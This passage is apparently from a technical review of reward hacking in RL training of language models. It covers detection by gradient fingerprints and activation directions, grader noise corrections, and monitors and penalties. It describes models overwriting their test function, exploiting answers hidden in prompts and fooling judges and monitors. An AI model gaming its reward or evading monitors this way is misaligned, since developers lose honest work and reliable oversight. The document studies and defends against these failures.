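A policy gradient is noisy partly because it depends on what the policy happens to sample. If a correct solution is available, one can instead compute the gradient that makes it more probable. *CompassPlay* (2026) compares the two approaches in self-play, where a proposer invents coding tasks and a solver attempts them. The proposer's reward is the cosine between two gradients of the solver's loss, one on a verified solution to the new task and one on reference solutions to 32 mathematics problems. Two variants replaced the solution gradients with score-function estimates, one for the reference problems only and the other for both the reference problems and the new task.

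Training for 200 steps with solution gradients took 93 GPU-hours and gave higher accuracy than either variant reached in the same time. With score-function estimates on both sides, 200 steps took 161 GPU-hours. Each configuration was run only once, with the same random seed, and the settings for sampling the reference also differed.

Much of the advantage came from using less compute per step. Between steps 150 and 200, the variant with score-function estimates on both sides averaged 58.3% on coding and 48.1% on mathematics. Three runs with solution gradients averaged 58.4% and 50.4% over the same steps, with standard deviations between runs of 0.2 and 2.9 points. Therefore, after equal numbers of steps, the two methods were nearly tied on coding, and the gap in mathematics was within the variation between runs.

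The comparison is weak evidence about noise. *CompassPlay* reports final accuracy, not the variance of the gradients or their cosine similarity to a more precise reference. The grader ran Python programs to check answers, so the comparison mainly involved sampling noise, not grading errors. Solution gradients also show only how to make a given solution more probable, not what else the grader would reward. For example, the gradient of a correct sorting function will not reveal that a test suite also passes lookup tables.

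An alignment score, the cosine with a trusted gradient, is itself a proxy reward, and a policy trained on it can exploit it like any other. In a further experiment, on theorem proving, the proposer was given the theorem whose proof supplied the reference gradient, and it learned to submit near-copies of that theorem. Near-copies reached 96% of its submissions by iteration 75. Multiplying the cosine by a measure of novelty kept their share below 0.5% between iterations 60 and 150.

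### Fingerprints of individual answers

Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, sort individual answers without using a trusted gradient. For each answer to a prompt, they compute the gradient of the model's loss on the answer's text, including the written reasoning. This gradient is the rollout's score with its sign reversed. The calculation does not use the reward, so random grading errors cannot distort a fingerprint.

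A full gradient has billions of entries, so the method compresses it. Wang and colleagues choose the five layers that change the model's activations most, add small trainable adapters there, and compute gradients only for the adapters. A random projection reduces the number of entries further, and dividing the result by its norm leaves only its direction, which serves as the answer's fingerprint. A clustering algorithm divides the fingerprints into two groups. A reviewer, here a strong language model, reads the 16 answers nearest each group's centre and decides which group contains the hacking. The method scores every other answer by its distances to the two centres.

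The experiments covered two kinds of loophole. In mathematics and coding tasks, the prompt contained the correct answer, disguised as something harmless such as a problem number. Wang and colleagues could detect whether the model used it by substituting a wrong answer and checking whether the model still succeeded. In multiple-choice logic questions, the model could guess, and they used GPT-5 to judge whether the model's reasoning supported its choice.

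Detection was measured by the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged answers that were hacks with the share of hacks flagged. Fingerprints scored about 80% on the logic and coding tasks. TRACE, which cuts the reasoning short to see how early the model can give a rewarded answer, scored about 60% on both. A language model that read the reasoning scored about 40% on logic and 10% on coding. The fingerprints had a small advantage because they used labelled examples and the other two methods did not. On mathematics, the fingerprints worked from the earliest checkpoints but became less accurate once more than 90% of answers were hacks, because the clustering algorithm tends to produce groups of similar size.

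Wang and colleagues also used the scores to choose answers for fine-tuning. They stopped reinforcement learning before hacking dominated, sampled answers that earned the reward, and fine-tuned on a selected subset. The table shows test accuracy for the logic questions and, for the other tasks, the percentage of test problems solved without the loophole.

| Training | Mathematics | Coding | Logic |
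|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint before fine-tuning | 30.5 | 19.6 | 45.6 |
| Fine-tuning on a random subset | 32.0 | 15.9 | 48.3 |
| Fine-tuning on answers chosen by TRACE | 35.0 | 15.4 | 50.4 |
| Fine-tuning on answers chosen by fingerprints | 37.1 | 23.3 | 53.5 |
| Continued reinforcement learning with the loophole | 5.7 | 16.2 | 44.3 |
| Reinforcement learning without the loophole | 48.4 | 36.5 | – |

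In the mathematics task, 88% of the answers chosen by fingerprints passed the substitution test, compared with 71% for TRACE. But clustering separates the fingerprints by their largest difference, which may not be hacking. The labelled examples show which cluster matches what the developers intended, but only if the reviewer recognises the hack.

### The direction of accumulated updates

Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, study the total change in the model's weights since training began. For each weight matrix, they compute $\Delta W_t = W_t - W_0$ and use a singular value decomposition to split it into a sum of simple changes, ordered by size. The largest gives the dominant direction in which the matrix's output has shifted.

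The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics problems with the same kind of disguised answers and compared the dominant directions at step 20 with those at step 80. In a clean run, the similarity averaged about 0.8. In a run that learned to use the disguised answers, it was about 0.2 lower, and in some layers it fell below 0.1.

These similarities are hard to interpret on their own, because the change at step 80 includes the change at step 20. If training consisted of four 20-step updates of equal length, all at right angles to each other, the total change would still have a cosine of 0.5 with the first update. A turn in direction also doesn't prove hacking, since learning a better legitimate method may cause one too.

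Deng and colleagues used the clean direction to restrict training. They first ran a few supervised steps on clean data and kept the $K$ largest output directions of the resulting change, as the columns of a matrix $U$. During reinforcement learning, they replaced each gradient matrix $G$ with

$$G' = U \Lambda U^{\top} G,$$

where $\Lambda$ is a diagonal matrix of weights that add up to 1, with larger weights for larger clean changes. For $K = 1$ this is an ordinary projection. For larger $K$ it also shrinks the gradient, since every weight is below 1.

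| Training | Highest true reward | After one pass | After two passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.505 | 0.190 | 0.000 |
| Trusted directions, K = 1 | 0.522 | 0.516 | 0.514 |
| Trusted directions, K = 5 | 0.530 | 0.518 | 0.529 |
| Trusted directions, K = 10 | 0.541 | 0.532 | 0.510 |

Without the restriction, the proxy reward levelled off near 0.9 within about 50 steps as the policy learned the shortcut. With $K = 1$, it did not reach that level in 400 steps. A general slowdown in learning cannot fully explain this difference, because the true reward peaked slightly higher with the restriction. The comparison did not include a run restricted to random directions, which would have shown how much the clean directions themselves contribute. Deng and colleagues call the study preliminary, and it covers one small model and one loophole.

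### Directions in activation space

Researchers also study directions in the space of a model's activations instead of its parameters. A steering vector is one such direction, which they add to the activations at one layer without changing the model's weights. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues, 2026) trains the steering vector with the policy gradient. The vector's few thousand numbers then contain what the model has learned from the reward.

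For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a vector trained at the last layer with a reward that checked only the final answer closed more than half of the gap in mathematics accuracy between the untrained model and full training. The vector mainly made the model more likely to open its answer with the word "To". Adding "To" to the end of each prompt, without any vector, raised accuracy by 10 to 11 points, about three-quarters of the vector's gain. For Llama-3.1-8B, the corresponding word was "Step".

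Vectors at other layers were harder to interpret. As the effect of an early vector travelled through the network, it became nearly perpendicular to the vectors that training had produced at later layers. But by the final layer, the average effects of vectors from any two earlier layers had a cosine similarity of at least 0.75. Two vectors can therefore point in different directions inside the network and still change its output in similar ways. Vectors often worked in related models, but a set trained on Qwen2.5-Math-7B lowered the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

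Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, started from a suspected behaviour instead of a reward. They trained two small models in the coding setup mentioned earlier, where a model can overwrite its own tests. They wrote 80 pairs of sentences about everyday matters that differed only in whether they described an illegitimate shortcut. They averaged the difference in activations over 60 pairs and used the other 20 to check the resulting direction. They used the same method to build directions for deception and for awareness of being evaluated.

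A rollout's score for each direction is the projection of its activations onto that direction. The average shortcut score rose with the rate of hacking and stayed level in runs where the models couldn't change the tests. A randomly chosen hacking rollout had a higher shortcut score than a randomly chosen non-hacking rollout 97% of the time. For control directions such as verbosity and formality, the figure was 51% to 57%. The deception and evaluation directions followed hacking less closely. Reinforcement learning hardly changed any of the three directions, with a cosine of at least 0.99 between each direction before training and the same direction after.

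This method can confirm a suspected hack, but it will not find one that nobody thought to describe. Overwriting the tests is also easy to recognise from the program itself, so the high score doesn't show that the direction would detect subtler exploits.

### A reliability check with two halves

Before interpreting any estimated gradient, developers need to know how much of it is noise. They can find out by dividing the rollouts into two independent halves and computing a gradient from each. Let $g$ be the grader's average direction, with its length included. The two estimates are $g + n_1$ and $g + n_2$, where the noise terms have average squared length $\tau^2$. If the noise spreads roughly evenly over very many dimensions, the two noise terms are almost at right angles to each other and to $g$. The cosine between the halves is then

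$$c \approx \frac{\lVert g \rVert^2}{\lVert g \rVert^2 + \tau^2}.$$

Pooling the halves cuts the average squared noise to $\tau^2/2$. The pooled estimate therefore has a cosine with the grader's average direction of

$$\frac{\lVert g \rVert}{\sqrt{\lVert g \rVert^2 + \tau^2/2}} = \sqrt{\frac{2c}{1+c}}.$$

The last column of the table shows how many rollouts would bring this cosine to 0.9, as a multiple of the number already used.

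| Cosine c between halves | Cosine of one half with the grader's direction | Cosine of the pooled estimate | Rollouts needed for 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 211 times |
| 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.43 | 19 times |
| 0.3 | 0.55 | 0.68 | 5 times |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.82 | 2.1 times |
| 0.8 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.5 times |

The pooled estimate is considerably better than a cosine of 0.1 between halves suggests. The formula applies to cosines between gradients, so the repeat measurements in *GradAlign*, which are correlations between lists of scores, can't replace $c$.

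Real noise may be concentrated in far fewer dimensions than the model has parameters. If it effectively fills 400 dimensions, the cosine between two halves with no signal will vary around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.05. An observed $c$ of 0.05 would suggest a pooled cosine of 0.31, but it could be due to chance. Shuffling the rewards among each prompt's rollouts and recomputing $c$ many times shows what values chance produces.

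If both halves contain the same prompts, a high $c$ shows that the estimate is precise for those prompts. Using different prompts in each half also tests whether the direction holds for other prompts of the same kind. If the reward comes from a timer, the halves should run at different times, since drift that affects both would look like signal. If it comes from a judge, both halves should use fresh verdicts, because reusing a saved score repeats its error.

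### Comparing two rewards

Noise also affects comparisons between a proxy and a trusted reward. Suppose their exact gradients have a cosine of $\rho$, and each gradient is estimated from its own rollouts. If the estimates have cosines $r_a$ and $r_b$ with their exact gradients, the measured cosine is about $\rho\, r_a r_b$. Two identical rewards would have a measured cosine of only 0.18 if each had a $c$ of 0.1. A low measured cosine can therefore be due to too few rollouts rather than real disagreement between the rewards.

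Reusing the same rollouts for both rewards can have the opposite effect, because the estimates then share much of their sampling noise. If both have the same signal-to-noise ratio and the scores' lengths are unrelated to the rewards, the measured cosine is about

$$\frac{\rho\,\mathrm{SNR} + \kappa}{\mathrm{SNR} + 1},$$

where $\kappa$ is the correlation between the two sets of advantages. When noise dominates, the result approaches $\kappa$, the statistic that Ye and Benton use, whatever the angle between the gradients.

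The earlier example of a judge that passed every answer containing a certain phrase shows the size of both effects. Its gradient has a cosine of 0.38 with the intended gradient, and its rewards have a correlation of 0.52 with the true rewards. If $c$ is 0.1 for both gradients, the measured cosine is about 0.07 with separate rollouts and about 0.50 with shared rollouts.

Comparing across halves removes both distortions. Let $a_1$ and $a_2$ be the estimates for one reward from the two halves, and $b_1$ and $b_2$ those for the other. Then

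$$\hat\rho = \frac{a_1 \cdot b_2 + a_2 \cdot b_1}{2\sqrt{(a_1 \cdot a_2)(b_1 \cdot b_2)}}$$

estimates the cosine between the exact gradients, since each product combines independent rollouts. It becomes unstable when either product under the square root is close to zero, and then only more rollouts will help.

The difference between two rewards is also a reward, and its gradient is often more informative than the cosine because it shows what one grader encourages and the other does not. In the sorting example, the proxy minus the true reward is 1 for the lookup table and 0 for the other two outputs. The gradient of this difference is (−0.10, −0.06, 0.16), which raises only the parameter for the lookup table.

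### Noise from real graders

None of these studies measured how much the noise of a real compiler, timer or tournament changes the direction of an estimated gradient. The coin-flip test in *GradAlign* comes closest, but it used artificial errors and measured which problems the method selected. Measuring the change in direction would require a fixed checkpoint and a reference gradient estimated from many more rollouts and repeated gradings.

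Part of the answer is available without computing any gradients. If a developer grades the same rollouts twice and the errors are random, the correlation between the two sets of pass–fail rewards for a prompt is

$$\frac{J^2 p(1-p)}{q(1-q)} = \frac{1}{M},$$

where $p$ is the true pass rate, $q$ the observed one, and $M$ the number of times as many rollouts the noisy grader needs. With $\rho_0 = 0.1$, $\rho_1 = 0.2$ and $p = 0.3$, the correlation is 0.48, which corresponds to the multiplier of 2.1 found earlier. The developer doesn't need to know the error rates. For a timer, the two gradings should be far enough apart for the state of the machine to change.

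### Errors that pass the checks

Neither check detects persistent errors. A test suite that accepts the lookup table accepts it in both halves and on every regrading. With enough rollouts, $c$ approaches 1 even though the grader's gradient does not point in the intended direction. Errors that depend on an output's content add their covariance term to the expected gradient, so the check counts them as signal.

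Detecting a grader's flaws takes information from outside the grader. A trusted grader can score a sample of the same rollouts, as Ye and Benton's expert did, and comparing the advantages then shows where the two graders disagree. The trusted grader must not share the flaw, which is hard to guarantee when both are language models. Labelled cases need less grading. A developer who adds one known lookup table to a group will see at once that it earns a positive advantage. Labelled cases work only for flaws that someone has thought of or found by reading the outputs with the largest advantages.

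Both kinds of evidence can become outdated, because the angle between the proxy and true gradients can change during training. Developers therefore need new rollouts and new trusted gradings at later checkpoints.

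## Corrections, repeated grading and limits on optimisation

The remedy for an unreliable reward depends on what is wrong with it. If the gradient estimate is too noisy, more rollouts, better baselines and repeated gradings reduce its variance. If the grader favours wrong outputs on average, the estimate is biased, and only changing the grader or its rewards can help. If the grader is accurate near the starting policy but not far from it, developers have to limit how far training goes or keep the grader up to date. Some methods that researchers present as corrections for bias change something else.

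### Correcting rewards with known error rates

Cai and colleagues propose two corrections that use a grader's error rates. Their backward correction replaces the observed reward $R$ with

$$\hat R = \frac{R - \rho_0}{J}.$$

If $\rho_0 = 0.1$ and $\rho_1 = 0.2$, the corrected reward is 1.29 for a pass and −0.14 for a failure. It averages 1 for a correct output, which passes 80% of the time, and 0 for a wrong output, which passes 10% of the time. The corrected reward is therefore an unbiased estimate of the true reward.

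The forward correction multiplies each rollout's score by a weight instead of changing the reward. The weight is $\rho_1 - 1$ for a failure and $\rho_1$ for a pass, or −0.8 and 0.2 in the example. The weights average zero over correct outputs and $-J$ over wrong ones, so on average the update only lowers the probability of wrong outputs. Because the average score is zero, this has the same effect as raising the probability of correct outputs, and the expected update is $J\,\nabla_\theta V^*$. Cai and colleagues prefer this method when $\rho_0$ is hard to estimate, since it needs only $\rho_1$.

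One formula covers both forward weights:

$$w = R - (1 - \rho_1).$$

The forward weight is the observed reward minus a constant baseline. A constant baseline never changes the expected gradient, so the forward correction has the same expected gradient as no correction, whatever value of $\rho_1$ the trainer uses. The backward correction multiplies the expected gradient by $1/J$, which changes its length but not its direction.

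Errors that depend on an output's content don't alter this conclusion. The forward correction leaves their covariance term unchanged, and the backward correction divides it by $J$, like every other term. With one pair of error rates for all prompts, the backward correction cannot improve the combined direction over many prompts. It could if the trainer knew each prompt's own $J_x$, because dividing by $J_x$ would restore the weight of prompts with unreliable grading.

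Group standardisation would cancel both corrections because it removes any constant shift or positive rescaling of the rewards, so Cai and colleagues leave it out of their corrected runs. The backward correction uses a leave-one-out baseline and a fixed or slowly changing scale, and the forward correction subtracts no group mean.

### What explains the reported gains

Cai and colleagues trained four models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on mathematics problems, using eight rollouts per problem. When they flipped verdicts at random with $\rho_0 = 0.1$ and $\rho_1 = 0.2$, both corrections did better than uncorrected training and came close to training with a perfect grader.

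In a harder test, the false negative rate was 5% for some answer formats and 45% for others, while the false positive rate was 20% for all of them. A 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 20.3% on six benchmarks before training and 17.6% after uncorrected training. It averaged 31.2% after training with the backward correction and 31.9% with the forward one. Neither correction changes the expected direction, so a better expected direction can't explain gains of this size.

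Lower variance is not a likely explanation either. If the scores' lengths are unrelated to the rewards, the noise from one rollout is proportional to

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(R - b)^2\big] = q(1-q) + (q - b)^2,$$

where $b$ is the baseline and $q$ the observed pass rate. With error rates of 0.1 and 0.2 and a true pass rate of 0.3, this is 0.21 when the baseline is the observed mean, 0.31 with no baseline, and 0.45 with the forward correction's baseline of 0.8. The forward baseline is about as good as the mean only on easy prompts.

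The backward correction enlarges the reward gradient, which has the same effect as raising the learning rate and weakening the KL penalty. This probably made little difference, because the penalty's coefficient was only 0.001 and AdamW divides each parameter's gradient by a running estimate of its size, which cancels most of the effect of multiplying the gradient by a constant.

Leaving out standardisation may matter more. In ordinary GRPO, a group of eight failures contributes nothing, but under the forward correction each failure has a weight of −0.8, so the update makes all eight less likely. Leaving out standardisation also changes the relative weights of prompts. Uncorrected training damaged unrelated abilities too. The Llama model's accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, fell from 73.9% to 43.9%, while both corrected versions stayed near 74%. Random errors with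 a positive $J$ should slow learning rather than cause this kind of damage, so the uncorrected run may have become unstable for reasons that a different scaling avoids. None of the five conditions in the random-noise experiment tests this by combining uncorrected rewards with the baseline and scale of the corrected runs.

Cai and colleagues also tested the corrections with wrong error rates. These hardly affected the forward version, as expected of a change in a constant baseline, but the backward version performed worse when the rates were too high. With a leave-one-out baseline, a wrong rate can change only the size of the update, so this result suggests that the size had some effect.

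### Appeals to a second grader

Outside artificial experiments, developers have to estimate $\rho_1$. Cai and colleagues sent a random tenth of the answers that a rule-based checker rejected to TinyV, a 1.5-billion-parameter language model trained to recognise correct answers. Suppose that the checker passes 300 answers and rejects 724, and that TinyV accepts 10 of the 72 it sees. The rejected answers then contain about 100 correct ones, and if every pass is genuine,

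$$\hat\rho_1 = \frac{100}{100 + 300} = 0.25.$$

The trainer smooths this estimate over successive steps because the rate changes with the policy. TinyV's false positives inflate the estimate. If TinyV also accepts 3 wrong answers among the 72, the estimate rises to 0.30.

The table gives average accuracy on the six benchmarks. "Appeals" means that TinyV's acceptances overturned the checker's rejections.

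| Model | Before training | Checker only | TinyV only | Checker with appeals | Appeals and forward correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3 | 31.6 | 27.0 | 30.1 | 33.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2 | 50.8 | 49.6 | 51.2 | 53.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 12.6 | 15.9 | 8.7 | 14.1 | 17.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2 | 41.1 | 29.6 | 39.3 | 43.1 |

Appeals alone lowered accuracy for three of the four models. Rechecking a tenth of rejections can remove at most about a tenth of the false negatives, so there was little to gain. The forward correction added 2 to 4 points, but the cause is again unclear because the control is missing.

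Consulting TinyV on every rejection has worked better. Gupta and Joshi report gains of 2.6 to 2.8 points, with each training step taking 6% longer. A grader's accuracy on a fixed set of answers predicts such gains poorly. For example, another model, xVerify, was far more accurate than a rule-based checker but improved the trained policy by only 0.8 points.

Rechecking only the failures also reduces false rejections but increases false passes. If a grader with random errors gets a second chance to pass each rejected output, $\rho_1$ falls from 0.2 to 0.04 and $\rho_0$ rises from 0.1 to 0.19, so $J$ improves from 0.70 to 0.77. On prompts with a true pass rate of 0.9, the number of rollouts needed falls from 4.5 to 1.9 times the number needed with a perfect grader. At a true pass rate of 0.02, it rises from 10.5 to 14 times that number, because nearly all the extra passes are false.

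### Noise-corrected GRPO

*Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025) applies the backward formula to Dr. GRPO, the variant that only subtracts the group mean. This subtraction removes the constant $\rho_0/J$, so the correction only multiplies every advantage by $1/J$. It still raised accuracy on GSM8K in every test with random flips. The table shows some of these tests.

| Model | ρ0 | ρ1 | Multiplier 1/J | Uncorrected | Corrected | Perfect grader |
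|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.4 | 69.4 | 71.2 | 74.3 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.3 | 0.4 | 3.3 | 62.2 | 68.3 | 74.3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.4 | 59.8 | 71.0 | 65.7 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.3 | 0.4 | 3.3 | 50.2 | 54.7 | 65.7 |

A change in the balance between the reward and the KL penalty can explain gains like these. El Mansouri and colleagues prove that noise lowers the end point of training when the penalty's weight is fixed, as in the model of Rad and colleagues. Dividing the rewards by $J$ removes this loss, and so does multiplying the penalty's weight by $J$. A developer who tunes the penalty for the noisy grader may therefore get the same benefit without knowing the error rates.

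The corrected Llama model did better with a noisy grader than the uncorrected one did with a perfect grader. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction acts as regularisation. A simpler possibility is that the penalty was too strong or the learning rate too low in the run with the perfect grader, so any multiplier above 1 would have helped. Chance may also have contributed.

For standard GRPO, they divide by an estimate of the standard deviation that the true rewards would have had:

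$$Z = \mathrm{Var}(\hat R) - \frac{\bar r\,\rho_1(1-\rho_1) + (1 - \bar r)\,\rho_0(1-\rho_0)}{J^2},$$

where $\bar r$ is the group's mean corrected reward and $\sqrt{Z}$ is the divisor. The subtracted term is the variance that grading errors add. Random errors make GRPO's weights more equal between hard and moderately difficult prompts, and this method restores the clean weights, so it can change the combined direction. In small groups $Z$ is unreliable. With error rates of 0.1 and 0.2 and seven passes out of eight, it is −0.09, and a small positive floor that the trainer chooses then sets the size of the update.

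With two off-the-shelf reward models as graders, the full method raised Qwen3-0.6B's accuracy from 76.5% to 79.1% with the first and from 72.4% to 75.2% with the second. El Mansouri and colleagues also tested corrected rewards divided by their own standard deviation, which scored 72.8% and 73.1%. Standardised corrected rewards give the same advantages as the baseline's standardised uncorrected rewards, so the two methods should differ only by chance. El Mansouri and colleagues instead take the drop from 76.5% to 72.8% as evidence that the variance adjustment is necessary. That 3.7-point drop, which should be due to chance, is larger than either gain from the full method.

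Under Dr. GRPO, the same reward models gave gains of 2.3 to 6.7 points, and a much noisier one gave gains of 1.5 and 0.1 points on programming problems. El Mansouri and colleagues estimated the error rates by altering numbers in correct answers or adding bugs to correct programs. The policy's own mistakes may be harder to spot than these deliberate errors, in which case the true $\rho_0$ is higher than the estimate.

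Corrections based on error rates cannot remove persistent errors. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which the reference answers were the model's own wrong answers, and the forward correction failed even when it used the true error rates. They found no test of either correction on errors that a policy could learn to trigger.

### How often to repeat a grading

Repeating each grading and averaging the results reduces random error directly, but the same money could buy more rollouts. Suppose that a trainer samples $N$ rollouts and grades each one $m$ times. Let $v$ be the variance between rollouts that would remain with perfectly averaged grades, and $\sigma^2$ the variance between repeated gradings of the same rollout. A rollout costs $c_s$, including its share of the training update, and a grading costs $c_g$. The variance of the average and the total cost are

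$$\frac{1}{N}\left(v + \frac{\sigma^2}{m}\right) \qquad \text{and} \qquad N\,(c_s + m\,c_g).$$

For a fixed budget, the best $m$ minimises their product, in which $N$ cancels:

$$v\,c_s + \sigma^2 c_g + m\,v\,c_g + \frac{\sigma^2 c_s}{m}.$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $m$ to zero gives

$$m = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2 c_s}{v\,c_g}}.$$

If the variances are equal and a rollout takes as much compute as 20 gradings, $m$ is 4.5. Four and five gradings per rollout are equally good, and either reaches a given precision with 71% of the compute needed when grading each rollout once. If a grading takes as much compute as a rollout, as it may with a large judge or a long timing test, one grading is best.

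The ratio $\sigma^2/v$ can be calculated without knowing either variance, because it equals $(1-c)/c$, where $c$ is the correlation within a prompt between two gradings of the same rollouts. For a grader with error rates of 0.1 and 0.2 on a prompt with a pass rate of 0.3, $c$ is 0.48, so the two variances are nearly equal. At a pass rate of 0.02, $\sigma^2$ is 9.5 times $v$, and the best number of gradings per rollout rises to 14. Grading each rollout 14 times then achieves the same precision as grading each once, at about a quarter of the total cost.

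The formula leaves out the other benefits of new rollouts, which may contain rare outputs or turn a unanimous group into a mixed one. It also assumes that the errors are independent, and repeated grading does not reduce errors that persist from one grading to the next.

### Choosing which persistent errors to repair

Persistent errors require changes to the grader, and some changes help far more than others. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, studied this with a network of about 100,000 parameters that multiplies single-digit numbers. The task has only 64 prompts and 100 possible answers, so they could calculate the expected gradient exactly, without sampling noise.

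Their grader accepted the correct answer and one wrong answer on every prompt. They varied how many prompts had the same wrong answer while keeping the number of errors constant. Before training, the wrong answer held about 13% of the probability on accepted answers. When each prompt had a different wrong answer, training reduced this share to 2.5% and accuracy reached 97.4%. When all prompts had the same wrong answer, its share averaged 16% after training and accuracy was 84.0%.

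The difference arises because all prompts share the same parameters. If the grader accepts a wrong answer on one prompt, that answer becomes more likely on every prompt, but rejections on the other prompts make it less likely again. If the grader accepts it on every prompt, there are no rejections to counteract the error. When Li, Pandey and Chen gave each prompt its own parameters, it no longer mattered whether prompts shared an error.

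Repairs that removed the same number of errors led to accuracies up to 38 points apart. The paper recommends first repairing errors that reward a mistake the model already makes on many prompts. The average for the fully shared error depended heavily on one run that collapsed. Whether training increased or reduced hacking depended on the learning rate, but the relation between sharing and hacking held at every learning rate at which training converged. This relation agrees with the results on leaky test suites, where wrong programs on one problem were mostly useless on others.

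Repairing a known flaw in a grader can leave similar flaws in place. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, researchers fine-tuned a judge to reject meaningless strings that it had wrongly accepted. This prevented all eight of the collapses that such strings had caused, but a new search found strings that the repaired judge still accepted 9% to 31% of the time. Using a trusted grader on only some training steps also has limits. When the usual grader rewarded a particular word, using the trusted grader on every tenth step meant that training that would have plateaued was only delayed. Preventing a collapse required the trusted grader on every second step, and the policy still produced the word.

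### Penalising and removing suspected hacks

Developers can also leave the flawed grader in place and add a monitor that flags suspicious rollouts. *Steering RL Training* compares several ways of using such a monitor. Qwen3-4B solved programming problems whose prompts named the function that would evaluate the solution, `run_tests()`. The model could replace the real tests by defining its own version of this function. It tried this in 0.09% of its answers before training. In every run without an intervention, it learned the trick within about 100 steps, and in the final evaluation 79% of its answers passed only because they used its own tests.

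A penalty subtracted the full reward for correctness from each flagged rollout, while screening removed flagged rollouts from the gradient. With a monitor that made no mistakes, the penalty kept hacking near 0% and screening kept it at 0.9%. Screening let some hacking develop because correct programs that also replaced the tests kept their reward. The policies trained with these methods both solved more problems than one trained without the loophole.

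With imperfect monitors, hacking exceeded 20% in four runs with screening and in one with a penalty. A simple calculation suggests why. If a hack earns 1, the monitor catches it with probability $h$, and the penalty is $c$, the hack's average reward is $1 - hc$. With $h = 0.9$ and $c = 1$, this is 0.1, which is below the average reward on most prompts, so training makes the hack less likely. Under screening, the 10% of hacks that the monitor misses keep their full reward, so training still reinforces them, but more slowly.

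The penalty can fail when honest success is rare. If the average reward is 0.05, a hack that averages 0.1 after the penalty still has a positive advantage. Doubling the penalty lowers the hack's average to −0.8. *Steering RL Training* describes a run in which the penalty failed for this reason, and another in which a monitor screened out more than half of the rollouts and the hacks it missed dominated the rest.

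Accuracy alone did not determine how well a monitor worked. A linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's activations, was right about 80% of the time and prevented hacking in all three runs that used a penalty. An otherwise perfect monitor with 10% of its verdicts flipped failed in one run of three. A language-model judge was right only about half the time, but it caught 85% to 95% of hacks and gave some protection when used with a penalty. Less accurate monitors reduced coding performance more, and penalties reduced it by about 2 points more than screening did.

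Each setting had only three runs, and their results varied widely. In runs where the policy learned to hack the reward, the monitor's accuracy fell by about 16 points during training. One policy wrote much longer answers, on which the judge was less reliable. A monitor that affects the reward is part of the grader, so the policy can learn to exploit it as well.

The benchmark also tested inoculation prompting, which invites the model to exploit the loophole during training and removes the invitation afterwards. This reduced hacking in some runs, but in others the hacking persisted almost completely. Gupta and Joshi report a method from Wu and Tang that scores rollouts using the shortcut direction in activation space and lowers the advantage of those with high scores. It reduced Phi-4-mini's hacking rate from 99.9% to 24.9% and raised its true success rate from 1.2% to 12.0%.

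### Limiting optimisation

Early stopping and a KL penalty both limit how far the policy moves, and in the gold-model experiment the penalty did no better than stopping early. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, instead try to steer the policy towards regions where the reward is accurate. They maximise

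$$V(\theta) - \gamma\,\lVert \nabla_\theta V(\theta) \rVert^2,$$

where $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty. The gradient of the penalty involves $Hg$, where $g$ is the gradient of $V$ and $H$ the matrix of its second derivatives. $H$ is far too large to compute, but two gradients give an approximation for a small $\varepsilon$:

$$Hg \approx \frac{g(\theta + \varepsilon g) - g(\theta)}{\varepsilon}.$$

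The argument for this method is that penalising the gradient favours flat maxima, where small changes to the parameters hardly affect the reward. At a flat maximum, similar outputs should have similar proxy rewards. If the true reward never changes abruptly between similar outputs, any abrupt change in the proxy between them is an error, and a policy at a flat maximum is exposed to fewer such errors.

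The proof assumes that outputs are continuous and normally distributed, and that the distance between them can be measured. Neither assumption fits text directly. Ackermann and colleagues also say that the proof doesn't cover regions where the proxy is flat but wrong. A judge that prefers long answers of every kind may create such a region. A small gradient at the end of training also doesn't show that a policy is good, because the gradient vanishes for any softmax policy that always gives the same output. The penalty can help only by affecting which output training reaches.

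Gradient regularisation did better than a KL penalty in experiments with learned reward models, rule-based rewards and language-model judges. In one run on GSM8K, a 0.5-billion-parameter model learned to exploit its judge, and the gradient's norm rose as the true reward collapsed. With regularisation, the true reward did not collapse. Ackermann and colleagues also found that resetting the reference policy in the KL penalty during training led to flatter regions and more accurate rewards. Resets let the policy move further from its starting point overall, so a tighter limit on distance does not explain these gains.

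Averaging several reward models makes the proxy more accurate. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the true reward reached with an average of $n$ models approaches the ideal at a rate of $1/\sqrt{n}$. This requires the models' errors to cancel, so averaging reduces the effect of individual models' quirks but not of a preference they share. If the errors of any two models have a correlation of 0.5, averaging five models reduces the typical error by only 23%, and no number of models can reduce it by more than 29%. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading language models, used as judges, were equivalent to about two independent votes.

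Reward models extrapolate poorly, and retraining them on new comparisons as the policy trains addresses this because their data then cover the current policy's outputs. Ackermann and colleagues note that this can be expensive, which is one reason developers use KL penalties instead.

A grader that is not used in training can show when to stop training. Gupta and Joshi recommend recording a trusted reward alongside the training reward throughout. These measurements need samples as large as those for comparing win rates, about 800 outputs per checkpoint to detect a fall of 5 points. The held-out grader must also have different weaknesses from the training grader. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, policies trained with reasoning models as judges learned to write answers that also fooled the stronger judge used for evaluation.

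### Matching remedies to symptoms

| Symptom | Test | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
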